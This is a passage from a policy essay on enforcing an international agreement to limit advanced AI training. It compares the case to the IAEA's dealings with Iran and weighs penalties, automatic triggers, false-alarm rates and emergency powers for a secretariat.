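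His complaint has some merit. The IAEA itself calls the situation unprecedented, and inspectors cannot work safely at a site that may come under attack. Iran could still send the agency a written inventory without admitting inspectors, but it has not sent one. However, a list of the uranium's current locations would also help anyone choosing targets. A state that declares its data centres to an AI body would face the same problem if it expected other members to attack them.

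### How much AI could change in the meantime

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that, on one measure, the length of tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every 4.2 months. This measure uses tasks that a system completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need.

If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every 4.2 months, it would grow 1,024-fold over the 42 months of Iran's first case. Systems that could do one-hour tasks at the time of the alert could do tasks requiring about six months of full-time work by the time the case reached the Security Council. In the 15 months between the second finding and the report to the Council, task length would grow about twelvefold. These calculations are not forecasts. With a doubling time of seven months, the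 increase over 42 months would be 64-fold, and longer tasks do not translate directly into more danger.

Reviews of the rules could also be too slow. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil propose that states reconsider their compute threshold at least once a year, a period in which the same measure would grow about sevenfold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

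The draft's six days compare well, since the measure would grow by only about 3% in that time, but a large data centre could finish a banned training run in little more than a day, so inspectors who arrived on the sixth day might find a finished model. Scher and colleagues recognise that once someone has trained a dangerous model, limits on training are no longer enough and governments would need more invasive controls on its use. They also admit that a state with working data centres could break out of the agreement quickly. If the chips and factories were dismantled, breaking out might take a decade or more, but they preferred to keep today's AI services running.

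### What the penalties can do

| Tool | Who imposes it | What the violator loses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fine or market ban | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, or its European sales | The developer does not sell the model in Europe |
| Trade measures against uncertified states | Each member, under its own law | Exports made with AI | A large market is too costly to cut off |
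| Chip export controls | States in the chip supply chain | New chips | Installed chips keep working, and smugglers supply more |
| Sanctions | Security Council or willing states | Trade, finance and travel | A veto blocks them, or the target accepts the cost |
| Disruption of the project | States with the military or cyber means | The data centre, or time | Copies of the model survive, or the host state retaliates |

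A fine deters a company only if paying it costs more than complying. A company that expects its next model to transform its business might accept a fine of 3% of turnover, so the European Commission's power to take a model off the market is probably a stronger deterrent. Trade measures and chip controls suit slower problems, such as a government that will not regulate its developers, but neither would interrupt a training run already under way.

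Sanctions are slow too. The Security Council's sanctions on Iran probably helped bring about the nuclear agreement of 2015, more than eight years after the first were imposed. The UN sanctions that returned in 2025 have not reopened the bombed sites to inspectors.

In practice, a training run could be stopped within days only if the host state ordered a halt and enforced it, or if someone disrupted the run by force or cyberattack. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but would let countries escalate to other means of disrupting or slowing a superintelligence project. Their draft also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, which saves time because nobody has to prove the developer's intent. However, it would treat a company that miscounted its FLOP the same as a secret government programme, and a frightened rival might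 act before anyone found the mistake.

The strikes on Iran show that force can damage a nuclear programme without securing its material. They destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, and in October the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that he had seen no attempt to rebuild since June 2025. But the agency has lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It believes that more than 200 kilograms are still at one site, but cannot check this.

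An attacker would have a similar but worse problem with AI. Bombing a data centre would destroy scarce chips, which could delay a project for months, but the developer might already have copied the weights to another country. A cyberattack would be less violent, but the target could easily mistake it for the start of a larger attack. If the data centre were American or Chinese, the attacker would risk war with a nuclear power to stop a model it might not fully understand.

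Scher and colleagues seem to expect this kind of trouble, because their dispute procedure explicitly covers the misuse of protective measures. But a state can complain under it only after a measure has caused damage.

### Whether a penalty could bind the United States or China

No tool in the table could reliably force the United States or China to stop a project that its government wanted to continue. European fines can put pressure on American companies but not on the American government. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so it has few further restrictions to threaten. It could, as Belfield suggested, offer to lift the existing ones in return for compliance.

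The strongest threat either country can make against the other is to abandon the limits too. If China trained a banned model, the United States could resume training, and China would lose the American restraint it joined the agreement to get. This threat would deter a government that sincerely wanted the pause, but would do little against one that thought it was about to win the race. Carrying it out would also restart the competition the agreement was meant to stop.

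A dominant member can also protect friendly countries. Russia and China supported reporting Iran in 2006 but opposed it in 2026, and in a joint statement with Iran they called the second decision politicised and without legal basis. The United States might likewise oppose reporting a Gulf country that hosted an American company's data centres.

The best available way to enforce a finding is through each country's own law. The treaty could require every host state to pass a statute requiring its courts to halt a training run when the international body certifies a breach. An American court, for example, would then order an American company to stop. Congress could repeal the statute, and a president could try to ignore it, but both would have to act openly. Such a law would work much better against a company that defies its government than against a secret project run by the government itself.

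### Automatic triggers

If governments agree on a penalty in advance, they do not have to muster the political will to impose it during a crisis. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a penalty of this kind. If a participant complained to the Security Council of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop their return. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. Russia and China deny that this was valid, but the IAEA Board's resolution of June 2026 treats the revived measures as binding.

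The same principle could have shortened both Iranian cases. If the Board had been required to report to the Security Council within 30 days of a finding, it would have sent the first report about three months earlier and the second about 14 months earlier. But this rule would not have shortened the 22 months before the first finding, and might have lengthened them. Some members may have voted for the finding in 2005 partly because it had no immediate consequences. If sanctions had followed automatically, more members might have abstained or voted against it.

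A trigger should therefore depend on something that inspectors can observe without a vote, such as an operator disconnecting a monitoring device or refusing entry for 24 hours. An AI body could then require the operator to stop the affected chips until inspectors have visited the site. Dangerous capabilities would make a poor trigger, because current tests seldom settle whether a model is dangerous.

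Even simple triggers produce false alarms. Suppose an automatic system checks each of 200 sites once a week and wrongly reports a breach in 0.1% of checks. That is 10,400 checks and about ten false alarms a year. If real breaches occur twice a year and the system catches both, five out of six alarms are false. The body could require confirmation from a second, independent sensor. If that sensor had the same error rate, false alarms would fall to about one a century. But if each sensor catches only 80% of real breaches, both would detect the same breach only 64% of the time.

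That trade-off is acceptable for stopping a few chips for a day or two, because the owner can switch them back on. It is far too risky for sanctions or an attack, which should always require a human decision.

### Emergency powers for the secretariat

Triggers work only for events that negotiators have foreseen. For anything else, the secretariat may have to act before the members can meet. There is some precedent for giving officials part of this power. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU lets its AI Office revise the compute threshold in the AI Act. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further. It would let a technical body pause a whole class of training runs at once, and let the Director-General make thirty-day emergency changes covering chip clusters, research and training.

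The main argument for such powers is that they allow quick action, but a quick decision may rest on poor evidence, as Anthropic says the American directive against Fable 5 did. An international Director-General would probably make similar mistakes, and might also face pressure from a government that wanted to delay a rival's model.

The draft guards against abuse by giving council members a veto, but this would also let the United States or China cancel a pause on its own training. A better compromise would be an order that no single member could cancel, but that expired after seven days unless the council renewed it. The Director-General would have to give written reasons on the first day, and a common fund could compensate a company that turned out to be innocent. Seven days is about 8% of a three-month training run, so the delay would be annoying but ruinous for few companies.

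The risk of losing a state's consent is the hardest objection to answer, because Iran has repeatedly responded to Board decisions by giving inspectors less access or expanding its programme. After the vote in February 2006, Iran ended its voluntary cooperation, and within about a week the agency had removed every camera and seal that Iran's safeguards agreement did not require. After the finding of June 2025, Iran announced a new enrichment plant, and after the resolution that November, it ended its agreement with the agency on inspectors' return to the bombed sites.

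In 2006 Iran kept only the monitoring equipment that it was legally bound to accept. An AI body should therefore make sure the treaty requires any monitoring it cannot do without, and assume that voluntary monitoring will probably end in the first serious dispute. A state that is attacked may stop meeting even its legal duties. Since the attacks of June 2025, Iran has refused inspections that its safeguards agreement requires, and the Board's votes have not changed that.
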